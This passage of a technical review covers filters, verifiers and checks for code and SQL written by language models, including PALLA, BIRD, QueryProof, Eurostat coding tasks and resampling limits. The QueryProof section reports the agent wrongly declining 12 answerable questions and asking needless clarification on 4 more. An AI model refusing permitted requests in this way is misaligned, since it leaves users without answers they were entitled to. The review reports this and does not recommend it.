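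*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) provides some evidence on whether correctness labels tie a detector to the problems it has seen. The researchers trained detectors on the internal states of two models, with unit tests as labels, and measured the probability that a detector ranks a correct program above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Detectors for Qwen3-Coder-30B trained on contest problems scored between 0.58 and 0.66 on a benchmark of practical programming tasks, about as well as detectors trained on that benchmark. The labels therefore did not confine the detectors to single problems, but much of what carried over was an ability to tell hard problems from easy ones. When the detectors had to rank programs for the same problem, in a programming language they had not trained on, they scored only 0.58 to 0.64.

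A prefix filter decides which of the model's attempts at a single task to abandon, so knowing that the task is hard doesn't help it. Campos and colleagues' results therefore weaken the reason Kim and colleagues give for their choice, but lend some support to the choice itself. The detectors also had access to far more than the text of a program, so they are only a rough guide to what a few lines of Python could learn.

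A direct test would take fairly little effort. PALLA could label the same 500 programs by their unit tests, keep only the filters that catch failures from several different tasks, and run those filters on the same 50 test tasks. Kim and colleagues argue against correctness labels but don't report this comparison, so it is still unknown how many programs a filter could have stopped among those that compile but fail their tests.

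## Database engines as filters, and the wrong answers that pass

Kim and colleagues also used PALLA to learn filters for SQL queries, with the PostgreSQL engine as the oracle. The filters helped much less than they had with TypeScript. Only the weakest of the five models produced clearly more valid queries, and no model solved noticeably more tasks.

### Filters for queries about Formula One

The tasks came from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns an English question into a query on a given database. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes the full benchmark, which covers 95 databases, and a smaller set called Mini-Dev, which has 500 examples and also comes in a PostgreSQL version. Kim and colleagues used one Mini-Dev database, `formula_1`, which holds racing results in 13 tables with 94 columns and about 493,000 rows.

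Of the database's 66 tasks, Kim and colleagues used 26 for learning, with five samples each, and 40 for testing, with ten each. This gave PALLA 130 learning samples, about a quarter as many as for TypeScript. They sorted the failed queries into seven groups: syntax errors, names used out of scope, grouping errors, wrong function arguments, mismatched types, missing tables or columns, and everything else. As before, each candidate filter had to accept the model's own valid queries and an outside set of 400.

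| Model | Queries that ran without filters | Failures in 400 samples | Caught by the model's own filters | Caught by Qwen2.5-1.5B's filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25% | 299 | 75% | 75% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 46% | 218 | 7% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 148 | 27% | 39% |
| Gemma3-12B | 78% | 87 | 24% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81% | 78 | 46% | 47% |

The failure counts follow from the published capture rates, which match these totals out of the 400 unfiltered test samples. The rates therefore measure how the filters performed on tasks that PALLA had not learned from.

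With all three rounds of filters, the share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's queries that ran rose from 25.2% to 37.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's share rose from 63.0% to 67.5%, but this gain and the small gains of the other three models could be due to chance. Pass@10 stayed about the same for every model.

The flat pass@10 doesn't rule out a small improvement. Qwen2.5-1.5B's validity rose by a factor of 1.5, so its share of correct queries could rise by at most about the same factor. Pass@10 would show a rise of that size only if there were many tasks among the 40 that the model solved in only a small fraction of its attempts.

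Errors in the benchmark could also hide a small gain. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) identifies errors in 263 of 498 Mini-Dev examples, or 52.8%. For instance, some reference queries for questions about schools lack the required condition `rtype = 'S'`. If the 40 test tasks had errors at the same rate, about 21 would be unreliable, with or without filters.

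### Why the filters caught so little

Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma3-12B had little to gain because about 80% of their queries already ran. PALLA had also worked poorly with competent models in TypeScript.

Qwen2.5-7B failed more often, but the learning set was small and yielded only 48 invalid queries, about seven for each error group. Kim and colleagues think these were too few for GPT-5.4-mini, which writes the filters, to find patterns that would recur in other tasks.

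Llama had more failures to learn from, about 70 if it failed as often on the learning tasks as on the test tasks. But its own filters caught only 7% of its test failures, or 9% by another figure in the same appendix. Kim and colleagues explain that many of Llama's errors cannot be caught from a prefix. GPT-5.4-mini proposed filters for these errors, but PALLA discarded the filters because they also rejected valid queries.

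The last column of the table makes this explanation less certain. Filters learned from Qwen2.5-1.5B caught 56% of Llama's failures, about eight times as many as Llama's own filters did. Perhaps Llama's queries contain recognisable faults that GPT-5.4-mini missed. Or the filters may be too strict for Llama, like the blank-space filter that rejected most of Gemma's TypeScript. Running them on Llama's valid queries would show which is true, but Kim and colleagues report only how many failures the filters caught.

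### A valid column that begins with an invalid name

Llama's queries often use `results.status`, a column that does not exist. The *Ergast Database User Guide* (Newell, 2021) describes a public Formula One database with the same 13 tables and 94 columns. Each row of its `results` table covers one driver in one race and stores the finishing status as a number, `statusId`. A separate `status` table lists the word for each number, such as "Retired".

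GPT-5.4-mini proposed a filter for this error. Reduced to one column, it works roughly like this:

```python
def missing_column(prefix: str) -> bool:
    q = prefix.lower()
    return ("from results" in q
            and re.search(r"\bresults\.status\b", q) is not None)
```

The symbol `\b` matches the edge of a word, so the pattern does not match `results.statusid` in a finished query. But `\b` also matches at the end of the text, and a prefix filter runs each time the model adds a token. If the model writes `status` and `Id` as separate tokens, the prefix ends in `results.status` after the first one, and the filter rejects a query that was about to become valid. This is likely to happen in good queries, because joining the `results` and `status` tables requires `results.statusId`.

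As with `xs.len` and `xs.length`, the filter has to wait for one more character. According to PostgreSQL's *Lexical Structure*, a name can continue with letters, digits, underscores or dollar signs, so any other character ends it. In the pattern, `[^\w$]` stands for one such character and replaces the final `\b`:

```python
re.search(r"\bresults\.status[^\w$]", q)
```

If `FROM results` is already in the query, the two versions behave as follows:

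| The prefix ends with | Original filter | Waiting filter |
|---|---|---|
| `ON results.status` | rejects | continues |
| `ON results.statusId` | continues | continues |
| `ON results.status =` | rejects | rejects |

The waiting filter misses the error if `results.status` is at the end of the query, but by then there are no tokens left to save. It would also reject a query that mentioned the column only in a comment, which is rare enough for PALLA's 1% tolerance. Kim and colleagues say that no prefix can soundly express errors of this type, but for this column the error does show in the prefix, one character after the point where GPT-5.4-mini's filter checked for it.

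### Table aliases

Waiting for the next character doesn't help when the query renames its tables. In SQL, an alias is a temporary name for a table within one query, and PostgreSQL's *SELECT* explains that it completely hides the real name. Consider these three queries:

```sql
-- invalid: results has no column called status
SELECT results.status FROM results;

-- valid: "results" is an alias for the table status
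SELECT results.status FROM status AS results;

-- invalid: the same error, hidden by an alias
SELECT T1.status FROM results AS T1;
```

The first two queries are identical up to `FROM`. The select list before it names the columns to return, and PostgreSQL looks those names up in the tables that come after `FROM`. A sound filter therefore cannot reject `SELECT results.status` until the model has written the table's name and any alias. GPT-5.4-mini's filter partly allows for this by requiring the text to contain `from results` or `join results`.

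A distributionally sound filter could reject the query earlier, because a model will rarely use `results` as an alias for another table. The third query is a bigger problem in practice, because BIRD's reference queries use aliases such as `T1` and `T2`, and a model that follows this style never writes `results.status`. To recognise the error, a filter has to find `results AS T1` and then search backwards for `T1.status`. A nested query may use `T1` again for a different table, so the filter must also track which part of the query each alias belongs to.

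One could write such a filter, but it would already do part of the engine's work. It would also save few tokens if the error is in the select list, since a short query is nearly finished by the time its tables appear. TypeScript is easier to check early because a function usually declares its parameters and variables before it uses them.

### Why a filter may not fit another database

A filter that rejects queries using `results.status` relies on the fact that the `results` table in `formula_1` has no `status` column. A school's database might have a `results` table for exams with a `status` column that contains "passed" or "failed", and the filter would reject correct queries there. It could also fail on `formula_1` if a developer later added a `status` column to `results`.

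Other filters should carry over between databases because they concern PostgreSQL itself. For example, models sometimes call `YEAR(date)`, a MySQL function that PostgreSQL lacks, and the call fails on any schema unless someone has defined the function. Most syntax and grouping errors are also independent of the schema. Kim and colleagues used one database for both learning and testing, so their results do not show how many filters were of this general type. On that database, each model's filters caught an average of 36.3% of that model's failures and 22.8% of other models' failures.

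A check that looks up the current tables and columns does not rely on learned facts, which can go out of date. It can also use information the engine lacks, such as what a company means by "revenue".

### Two gates around a data agent

Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built such checks into QueryProof, an agent that answers business questions by writing SQL. It uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and relies on a semantic layer, which consists of written definitions of how to compute each business measure and which rows count towards it.

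Lee tested the agent on 400 questions about two artificial company databases. Roughly half of the questions have no correct query. Some of these have two reasonable meanings, so the agent should ask which one the user wants. Others require data the company doesn't have or an action the agent is forbidden to take, so the agent should decline. Any query that runs in response to one of these questions is valid but wrong.

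A query has to pass static validation, which checks it before it runs, and post-execution verification, which checks it together with its result. The table lists the checks, each with an example of an error it would miss.

| Gate | Check | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The query only reads data | It reads the wrong data |
| Static | Tables, columns and aliases exist | The query uses the wrong one of two existing columns |
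| Static | No retired columns or forbidden joins | A permitted join counts some orders twice |
| Post-execution | The filters that the measure requires are present | The user meant a different measure |
| Post-execution | The query applies the requested period | It applies the period to shipping dates instead of order dates |
| Post-execution | The result is not empty | The result has rows, but the wrong ones |
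| Post-execution | No impossible values | The number is wrong but plausible |

The static gate is close to a validity oracle. It has a list of retired columns and forbidden joins that the database engine lacks, but it does not need the question. The post-execution gate uses part of the task, the measure and period specified in the question, but many errors involve neither. For example, the introduction's query for drivers with `points / starts > 10` would pass all seven checks, even though PostgreSQL's integer division would leave some drivers out.

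The check for an empty result can also reject correct queries. If a manager asks which orders from June are still unpaid, the right answer may be that there are none.

### How often the gates were wrong

To count false rejects, Lee ran the gates on 140 queries known to be correct, and they rejected none. This is good evidence that false rejects are uncommon on this benchmark, but it doesn't rule them out. If the gates rejected one correct query in fifty, they would still accept all 140 about 6% of the time.

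An earlier version did refuse correct queries, because one of its rules forbade any query that used two tables without a direct link between them. Customers and products, for example, may be linked only through a table of orders, and a query that goes through that table is fine. Lee found the fault by running the benchmark's reference queries through the static gate, then corrected the rule and added a test to keep the fault from returning. The count of zero is therefore partly a result of repairs on the same benchmark, and a new database might expose other faulty rules.

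False accepts were much more common. During development, 14 of the 86 answers that passed both gates (16%) were wrong. On a separate set of validation questions, 8 of 24 (33%) were wrong, though with so few answers the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 53%. Both gates rely on the same semantic layer, so a wrong definition of a measure can get past both.

Lee then ran the agent once on 80 test questions and compared it with a 32-billion-parameter model that received a prompt but no semantic layer or gates.

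| Outcome | 32B model | QueryProof |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16 | 24 |
| Wrong number for an answerable question | 4 | 0 |
| Answer to an ambiguous question | 16 | 4 |
| Answer to a question the data cannot answer | 13 | 9 |
| Query that failed to run | 16 | 0 |
| Rightly asked, declined or refused | 8 | 19 |
| Wrongly asked or declined | 7 | 24 |

The 32B model wrote 65 queries, of which 16 gave correct answers. Discarding only the 16 that failed to run would raise the share of correct answers from 25% to 33%. QueryProof returned 37 answers, of which 24 (65%) were correct. All 13 wrong answers were to questions it should not have answered. For example, if a user asks for the number of active customers and the company has never defined "active", a query that counts everyone who ordered this year can pass every check in the table, because nothing in the query or its result shows that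 the user might have meant something else.

QueryProof gained accuracy by being cautious, but it also declined 12 questions that it could have answered and requested unnecessary clarification on 4 more. On ordinary questions with one clear meaning, QueryProof and the 32B model each handled half correctly.

The comparison does not show how much the gates contributed, because QueryProof also had the semantic layer and separate rules for deciding when to ask or decline, and Lee did not test each part on its own. Lee also wrote the databases, the questions and the rules alone. Before the final run, Lee found that the agent's list of synonyms contained five phrases that could only have come from the test questions. Lee removed them but acknowledges that the test questions may have influenced other design choices.

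### Programs that return the wrong statistic

Official statistics pose a similar problem, because a figure for the wrong group or in the wrong unit can look normal. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to write Python programs that fetch data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. The benchmark has 30 tasks, such as finding the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. Each task names the dataset to use.

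Necula counts an answer as correct only if it meets six conditions at once:

1. The program runs and prints output in the required format.
2. It uses the right dataset.
3. It selects the right categories, such as the age group, sex and country.
4. The result has the right shape, such as a single number, a series or a ranking.
5. The values match the reference answer within a small tolerance.
6. The unit is right.

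The first condition is the validity check. A program that meets it but fails any of the others makes what Necula calls a silent error. For example, a program may use the whole population where the task needs the labour force, or GDP at current prices where the task needs GDP adjusted for inflation. Eurostat publishes all of these, so the request succeeds.

The program can also choose the right data and then read the wrong cell. Eurostat sends a table as one list of values, along with the order and size of its dimensions. A table with two sexes, three countries and four years becomes a list of 24 values. Counting from 0, the value for the second sex, third country and second year is at position 1 × 12 + 2 × 4 + 1 = 21. If the program assumes that years come before countries, it computes 1 × 12 + 1 × 3 + 2 = 17. That position exists, and it holds the second country's figure for the same year.

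### Metadata and extra attempts

Necula ran every task three times in each of four conditions. In the first, the model received only the task and the required output format. In the other three, it also received a metadata card listing the dataset's dimensions, codes and units. Two of those three conditions allowed up to three attempts if a program failed to run or printed output in the wrong format. Before each new attempt, the model received an error message in one condition and the original request again in the other.

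| Condition | Programs that ran | Correct | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 71 of 90 | 25 of 90 (28%) | 65% |
| Metadata | 69 of 90 | 46 of 90 (51%) | 33% |
| Metadata, retries with error messages | 90 of 90 | 69 of 90 (77%) | 23% |
| Metadata, retries without error messages | 87 of 90 | 69 of 90 (77%) | 21% |

Metadata nearly doubled the number of correct answers, although two fewer programs ran. Measuring only whether programs ran would have missed this improvement. Most of the gain came from better choices of category. Wrong categories caused 39 failures without metadata and only 4 with it. Most of the remaining errors were results in the wrong shape or unit, such as giving a change from 5% to 6% as a percentage instead of in percentage points.

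The conditions with retries scored another 26 percentage points higher, but the retries themselves probably account for only about half of that. All three conditions with metadata started from the same prompt, so their first attempts should have done about equally well. But 46 of 90 first attempts were correct in the condition without retries, compared with 55 and 59 in the two conditions with retries, probably mostly by luck. The retries then produced 14 more correct answers with error messages and 10 without, which is 16 and 11 percentage points.

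Some retries also compensated for a benchmark rule. In the condition with metadata and one attempt, 15 of the 21 programs that did not run had imported `sys`, a standard Python module that the benchmark's safety checker forbids. Some of these programs might have returned the right statistic if the checker had let them run.

The error messages made no measurable difference. After a failure, the model reached a correct answer in 14 of 20 cases with a message and in 10 of 15 without one. Necula's interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from −12 to +13 percentage points, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The messages covered only faults such as crashes and badly formatted output, not errors such as selecting the wrong age group.

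A retry starts only after the validity check fails, so a program that runs but returns the wrong statistic never gets a second attempt. This is why about a fifth of the programs that ran were still silently wrong in both conditions that allowed retries.

### Right answers that the scoring refused

Necula had run the first three conditions a day earlier with less complete instructions about the output. The scoring program required each entry in a ranking to list its country under the label `code`, but the instructions did not mention this, and the model often used `geo`. The program also required units in words, such as "million euro", but the model gave Eurostat's official code, `CP_MEUR`. Answers with the right data in the right order therefore counted as wrong.

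In that first run, the condition with retries and error messages scored 53%, compared with 77% after Necula completed the instructions. The original answers scored 74% when Necula rescored them with a rule that accepted any label for the country code, so nearly all of the difference came from the scoring. The benefit from retries was statistically significant only after this rescoring.

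## What a filter learns from validity labels and from correctness labels

Kim and colleagues gave PALLA validity labels because they expected correctness labels to tie its filters to particular problems. To see when that would happen, suppose a model writes one-line bodies for two TypeScript functions. One should return the largest number in a non-empty list `xs`, and the other should return the smallest.

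| Task | Body | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | `return max(xs);` | invalid |
| Largest | `return Math.min(...xs);` | valid but wrong |
| Largest | `return Math.max(...xs);` | correct |
| Smallest | `return min(xs);` | invalid |
| Smallest | `return Math.max(...xs);` | valid but wrong |
| Smallest | `return xs.sort()[0];` | valid but wrong |
| Smallest | `return Math.min(...xs);` | correct |

The compiler rejects `max(xs)` and `min(xs)` because TypeScript has these functions only as part of `Math`. It accepts `xs.sort()[0]`, but JavaScript sorts numbers as text by default, so this expression returns 10 as the smaller of 9 and 10.

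A filter can only keep or reject an output, so anyone who trains one on these labels has to merge two of the three.

| Labels merged | The filter should reject | Errors it cannot learn to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Valid but wrong, correct | invalid | all valid but wrong outputs |
| Invalid, valid but wrong | everything except correct | if it reads only the text, outputs that would be correct on another task |
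| Invalid, correct | valid but wrong | all invalid outputs |

A filter trained on validity labels can learn to reject `max(` without `Math.` in front, a rule that works on almost any TypeScript task. But `xs.sort()[0]` is labeled as a good example, so the filter would not learn to reject it from any amount of training data.

With correctness labels, `Math.max(...xs)` is labeled correct on one task and incorrect on the other. A filter that reads only the code can at best learn how often each piece of code was correct on the training tasks. If most of those tasks called for the largest number, the filter may learn to reject `Math.min`, and it will then reject the right answer when a user wants the smallest. It can also learn to reject `xs.sort()[0]`, which would help on new tasks because sorting numbers as text is nearly always a mistake.

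A classifier that also reads the task could label all seven rows correctly. To do so on new tasks, it would have to work out what each task requires and what each program computes, which is much harder than recognising a few patterns.

Putting invalid and correct programs in the same class makes sense only for a filter that runs after the compiler. No invalid programs reach such a filter, so its training data can leave them out.

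### The theory of learning from an invalidity oracle

In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) studied mathematically how many validity checks it takes to learn to avoid invalid output. One of their examples is a compiler for LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. Suppose a simple model chooses each character of a formula from the previous n characters. An opening brace further back than that cannot affect its choice, so if the model imitates real formulas as closely as possible, it will leave some braces unclosed. A model that always closes a brace within n characters and never nests braces imitates real formulas less well, but everything it writes compiles.

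In the formal setting, real examples x come from an unknown distribution p, and the learner has a class Q of candidate models. The learner can also send any x to an invalidity oracle, which returns Inv(x) = 1 if x is invalid and 0 otherwise. The goal is to

minimise Loss(q) = E_{x∼p}[L(q_x)] over all q in Q with Inv(q) = 0

where q_x is the probability that model q produces x, and Inv(q) is the probability that q produces something invalid. L is a function that falls as q_x rises and never exceeds a bound M, such as min(M, log 1/q_x). The loss is low when the model gives real examples a high probability. Without it, a model that wrote the same valid formula every time would be a perfect solution.

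No finite number of checks can prove that Inv(q), the probability that model q produces invalid output, is exactly zero. The learner therefore only has to keep Inv(q) below ε₂ and get within ε₁ of the best valid model's loss.

The number of checks needed depends on whether the learner must return a model from Q (proper learning) or may return a model outside it (improper learning). Hanneke and colleagues give a simple case where proper learning is impractical. In a version with a million models, model i writes 0 half the time and the number i the other half. All real examples are 0, and the oracle accepts only 0 and one secret number. A proper learner has to find the secret number, because every other model is invalid half the time. The real examples don't help identify it and each check tests one number, so the search takes about half a million checks on average. An improper learner can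 return "always write 0". This model is not in Q, but it is always valid and fits the examples better than any model in Q.

Hanneke and colleagues prove the same result for a more natural class, the uniform distributions over boxes in d dimensions. The number of queries a proper learner needs grows exponentially with d, even with unlimited computing time and unlimited real examples.

Their improper algorithm avoids this as follows:

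1. Find the model in Q that best fits the real examples and gives zero probability to every output known to be invalid.
2. Draw samples from this model and send them to the oracle.
3. If all the samples are valid, return the model. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the list and go back to step 1.
4. If R rounds pass without success, pick one of the R models at random and add a filter. The filter keeps an output only if the model from some later round could also have produced it, and replaces any other output with a fixed valid one.

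The filter works because later models had to avoid the invalid outputs that the oracle had already found. If a later model still shared many invalid outputs with the chosen one, the samples would almost certainly have included one of them, and step 1 would have ruled that model out. The filter also loses few real examples. It discards an example only if the chosen round was the last whose model could produce it. Each example has only one such round, so a random choice of round discards it with probability at most 1/R.

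Up to a constant factor, the algorithm needs M² log|Q| / (ε₁² ε₂) queries, where |Q| is the number of models in the class. This is polynomial, and halving the permitted share of invalid output only doubles the number of queries. Like PALLA, step 4 leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter, but for outputs the filter rejects, PALLA draws a new sample while this algorithm substitutes a fixed output.

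The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because they give every string some probability, however small, and so cannot satisfy step 1. Another theorem by Hanneke and colleagues tolerates a fixed share of invalid output and also needs only polynomially many queries, but they left open whether any algorithm can achieve this in a reasonable computing time. The bounds are also very large for modern models, because they include the term log|Q|, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one model. For a model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights, that is 24 billion. PALLA found useful filters for a model of that size from 500 programs in its first round.

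*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that two cases are easier. If the true distribution belongs to the model class and the learner minimises log loss, a stricter validity requirement needs few extra samples. A limited number of queries is also often enough when the valid region is simple, in the sense of having finite VC dimension.

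None of these guarantees involves a prompt. Suppose the real examples are TypeScript functions from public code. A model that writes a typical function whatever the prompt could meet both conditions, because its output resembles the examples and compiles. Treating each prompt and its answer as a single string x would make the loss favour answers that suit their prompts, but only because of the examples. The oracle would still check only whether the answer compiles.

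The theorems do not require the oracle to be a compiler. If a person marked every wrong answer as invalid, the same algorithm would keep the share of wrong answers below ε₂.

### CodeRanker's five sets of labels

In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of labelling wrong programs. Their system, CodeRanker, is a small classifier that reads a task and a Python program and estimates how likely the program is to be correct. It does not run the program, because generated code may be unsafe, unfinished or missing the libraries it needs. It scores 100 programs for the same task and returns the highest-scoring one.

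To make the training data, Inala and colleagues had four models write 100 programs for each training task in APPS, a benchmark of contest and interview problems. They ran the programs on the tests. A program that crashed, failed to parse or ran out of time had an "execution error", and one that ran but gave the wrong output had an "intent error". Python has no compiler that checks types in advance, so running without an execution error is the closest equivalent to validity. This check needs test inputs but no expected answers.

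Codex produced about 70,000 correct programs, 180,000 that ran but had intent errors, and 140,000 with execution errors. Validity labels would have marked the first two groups as good, and 72% of those programs were wrong. For GPT-Neo 125M, a much smaller model, the figure would have been 94%.

Inala and colleagues trained rankers on five sets of labels and tested them on 600 held-out tasks. The table shows the share of tasks where the top-ranked program was correct.

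| Labels | Codex | GPT-Neo 125M |
|---|---|---|
| No ranker | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| Correct, wrong | 37.6% | 4.2% |
| Correct, intent error, execution error | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| The same, with nine kinds of intent error | 36.5% | 6.5% |
| The same, with ten kinds of execution error | 38.6% | 5.7% |
| Ten kinds of execution error and the faulty line | 37.1% | 6.5% |

For Codex, three labels beat two by 12 tasks out of 600, and two of the more detailed schemes did worse than two labels. Inala and colleagues chose each ranker's best checkpoint on these same tasks and reported no error bars, so the difference may be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for GPT-Neo 125M, where all four of the more detailed schemes beat two labels. Inala and colleagues think that harder classification tasks stop a ranker from overfitting when nearly all of its examples are incorrect programs.

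They did not train a ranker on validity alone, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from validity. The table splits Codex's results before and after ranking into the two factors from the introduction, P(valid) and P(correct | valid).

| Tasks | Ran without error | Correct among those that ran | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, held-out | 70% → 87% | 37% → 46% | 26.0% → 39.6% |
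| APPS, test | 60% → 73% | 6.4% → 6.1% | 3.8% → 4.5% |
| HumanEval | 77% → 87% | 34% → 37% | 26.3% → 32.3% |
| MBPP | 75% → 93% | 49% → 45% | 36.4% → 41.8% |

On the held-out tasks, the ranker improved both factors. On the harder APPS test tasks and on two benchmarks it had not trained on, it still avoided programs that crash, but the share of correct programs among those that ran barely rose or fell. This may be partly because the ranker also found running programs for hard tasks, where few running programs are correct. Even so, most of what carried over to new tasks seems to have been the ability to spot execution errors.

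Changing the model had a similar effect. When Inala and colleagues ranked Codex's programs with rankers trained on the other models' programs, 82% to 84% of the chosen programs ran without error, nearly as many as with Codex's own ranker. But only 27% to 28% were correct, hardly more than the 26% without ranking. A ranker trained on programs from all four models did best, with 42.3% of its chosen programs correct.

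### Learned verifiers since 2025

Newer models make few of the errors that CodeRanker detected most easily. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that a syntax check removed only 1.3% of the Python programs generated by Qwen2.5-Coder models. They trained verifiers on pairs of one correct and one incorrect program for the same task, excluding programs with syntax errors, so the labels suit a filter that runs after a validity check.

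The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model's chosen answer was correct on CodeContests, a benchmark of programming contest problems. Each answer was chosen from 64 programs. The majority vote picks the program the model wrote most often.

| Filter applied first | Majority vote | 1.5B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Syntax check | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| Lint (a static check for likely errors) | 2.7% | 6.6% |
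| One test | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Ten tests | 17.1% | 18.1% |

The full test suite reached 20.7%. Validity checks hardly helped, partly because there were few invalid programs to remove and partly because the verifier already ranked programs with syntax errors low, at 97th of 128 on average. A single test helped far more than the verifier did and was faster, processing 132 programs per second compared with the verifier's 23 on hardware of roughly equal cost. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that learned verifiers are most useful when running a program takes a lot of computing resources, for example because each run needs its own container.

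The verifier often gave high scores to normal-looking programs with small errors, such as using `/` instead of `//` (Python's whole-number division) or removing items from a list while looping over it. CodeRanker had the same difficulty with programs that ran but gave the wrong output.

Some researchers still train models to predict test results without running any code, as *RM-RF* (2026) does for unit tests. Others now use general-purpose models. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) found that the best of these beat dedicated reward models for code on most measures, and recommended having a model write its own test cases.

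A verifier can also look for a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. This gives its verdict some evidence that a computer can check. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports a training run in which the accuracy of the verdicts fell from 74.8% to 57.8% over 100 steps, while the rate of successful counterexamples stayed at about 60%. The verifier had begun to attempt counterexamples for more programs, but its responses grew longer, and the share lost to aborted runs rose from 4.5% to 17.7%. Verdicts stayed more accurate in another run that controlled response length.

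### The ceiling on resampling

Rejection sampling works with any of these checks, and the potential gain is large if the check is perfect. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a DeepSeek model attempt real software bugs up to 250 times each. With one attempt per bug it fixed 15.9%, and with all its attempts it fixed 56% at least once. But in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show that an imperfect check limits the gain, however many samples are drawn.

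Consider a single task. Let p be the probability that an output is correct, τ the share of correct outputs that pass the check, and f the share of wrong outputs that pass. A draw is correct and passes with probability a = τp, and it passes at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The first output to pass is correct with probability a/s, whether it comes on the first draw or the hundredth, because the draws are independent. The probability that at least one of N draws passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Multiplying the two gives a formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves as part of a more general result:

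P(correct answer within N draws) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the last factor approaches 1 and leaves a/s, which is P(correct | passes).

For a validity check that accepts every correct output, this ceiling is P(correct | valid). In the introduction's example, 400 of 1,000 programs compiled and 100 were correct. If all 1,000 were written for a single task, one draw would give a correct answer 10% of the time, two draws 16%, five draws 23% and ten draws 24.8%, approaching a limit of 25%. Tests that accept all the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones would raise the limit to 100/190, or 53%.

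With many tasks, extra draws also add false accepts. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to results from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves them on 87% of draws. The rest are hard, and Llama solves them on 13% of draws. The benchmark's tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The table compares these tests with an imaginary compiler that accepts every correct program and 95% of wrong ones. Its percentages are shares of all tasks, and on the remaining tasks no program passes.

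| Draws allowed | Tests: correct | Tests: wrong | Compiler: correct | Compiler: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 55.9% | 41.9% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 56.5% | 43.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 56.5% | 43.5% |

Resampling with the compiler as the filter gains 0.6 percentage points in total, nearly all of it on the second draw. Resampling with the tests as the filter gains far more, but wrong answers also increase because the tasks left after a few draws are mostly hard.

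Whether the extra draws are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of draws is two with the tests and one with the compiler. Returning nothing is better once the harm exceeds about 1.3 times the good with the compiler, or about 5 times with the tests.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real samples. They used the original HumanEval tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four models tested. Weaker models also had lower ceilings on accuracy, and in many cases a weak model with unlimited draws would still be less accurate than a single answer from GPT-4o. *Examining False Positives under Inference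 Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar limit in mathematics, where more samples did not close the gap between automatic and human grading.

Iyengar's results are consistent with the finding about weaker models, though they seem to contradict it at first. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. These percentages are values of f, but the ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong. The share for the strong model is 5%, because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to detect.

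False rejects also lower the ceiling, unless the check accepts no wrong programs. If the tests that accept 10% of wrong programs also rejected half of the correct ones, the ceiling in the earlier example would fall from 53% to 50/140, or 36%. Correct programs fail tests in practice. Brown and colleagues ran CodeContests' own reference solutions and found that for 35 of 122 problems, at least one solution failed, often because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. So some correctness labels from such tests are wrong.

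False rejects do the most harm when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's study of a learned verifier for bug fixes, filtering reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1% when each bug got one attempt. The best policy was to ignore the verifier when there was only one attempt and apply it more strictly as the number of attempts grew.

The ceiling applies when the system picks at random among the outputs that pass. If a check also scores outputs, the system can return the one with the highest score, and the ceiling becomes the share of top-scoring outputs that are correct. A compiler gives every valid program the same verdict however often it runs, so its verdicts can't be used to rank valid programs. Learned verifiers do give scores, with mixed results. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many verifiers. On competition mathematics, its top-scoring answer was correct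 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language models acted as judges. On graduate-level science questions, it was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to one judge.

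## Enforcing TypeScript's type rules during generation

PALLA's filters and the learned verifiers discard a program that has gone wrong, and the model has to write another. Mündler and colleagues built a constrained decoding system, which blocks only the wrong token and lets the model continue from the text it already has.

### Why an ordinary compiler cannot judge half a program

The TypeScript compiler checks whether a finished program is valid. To block tokens during generation, the system has to check whether a partial program can still be completed into a valid one. Mündler and colleagues call a program that does this a completion engine.

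In their main example, CodeLlama 34B, an open model from Meta, has to write a function that tests whether a string represents a whole number. It has got this far:

```ts
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
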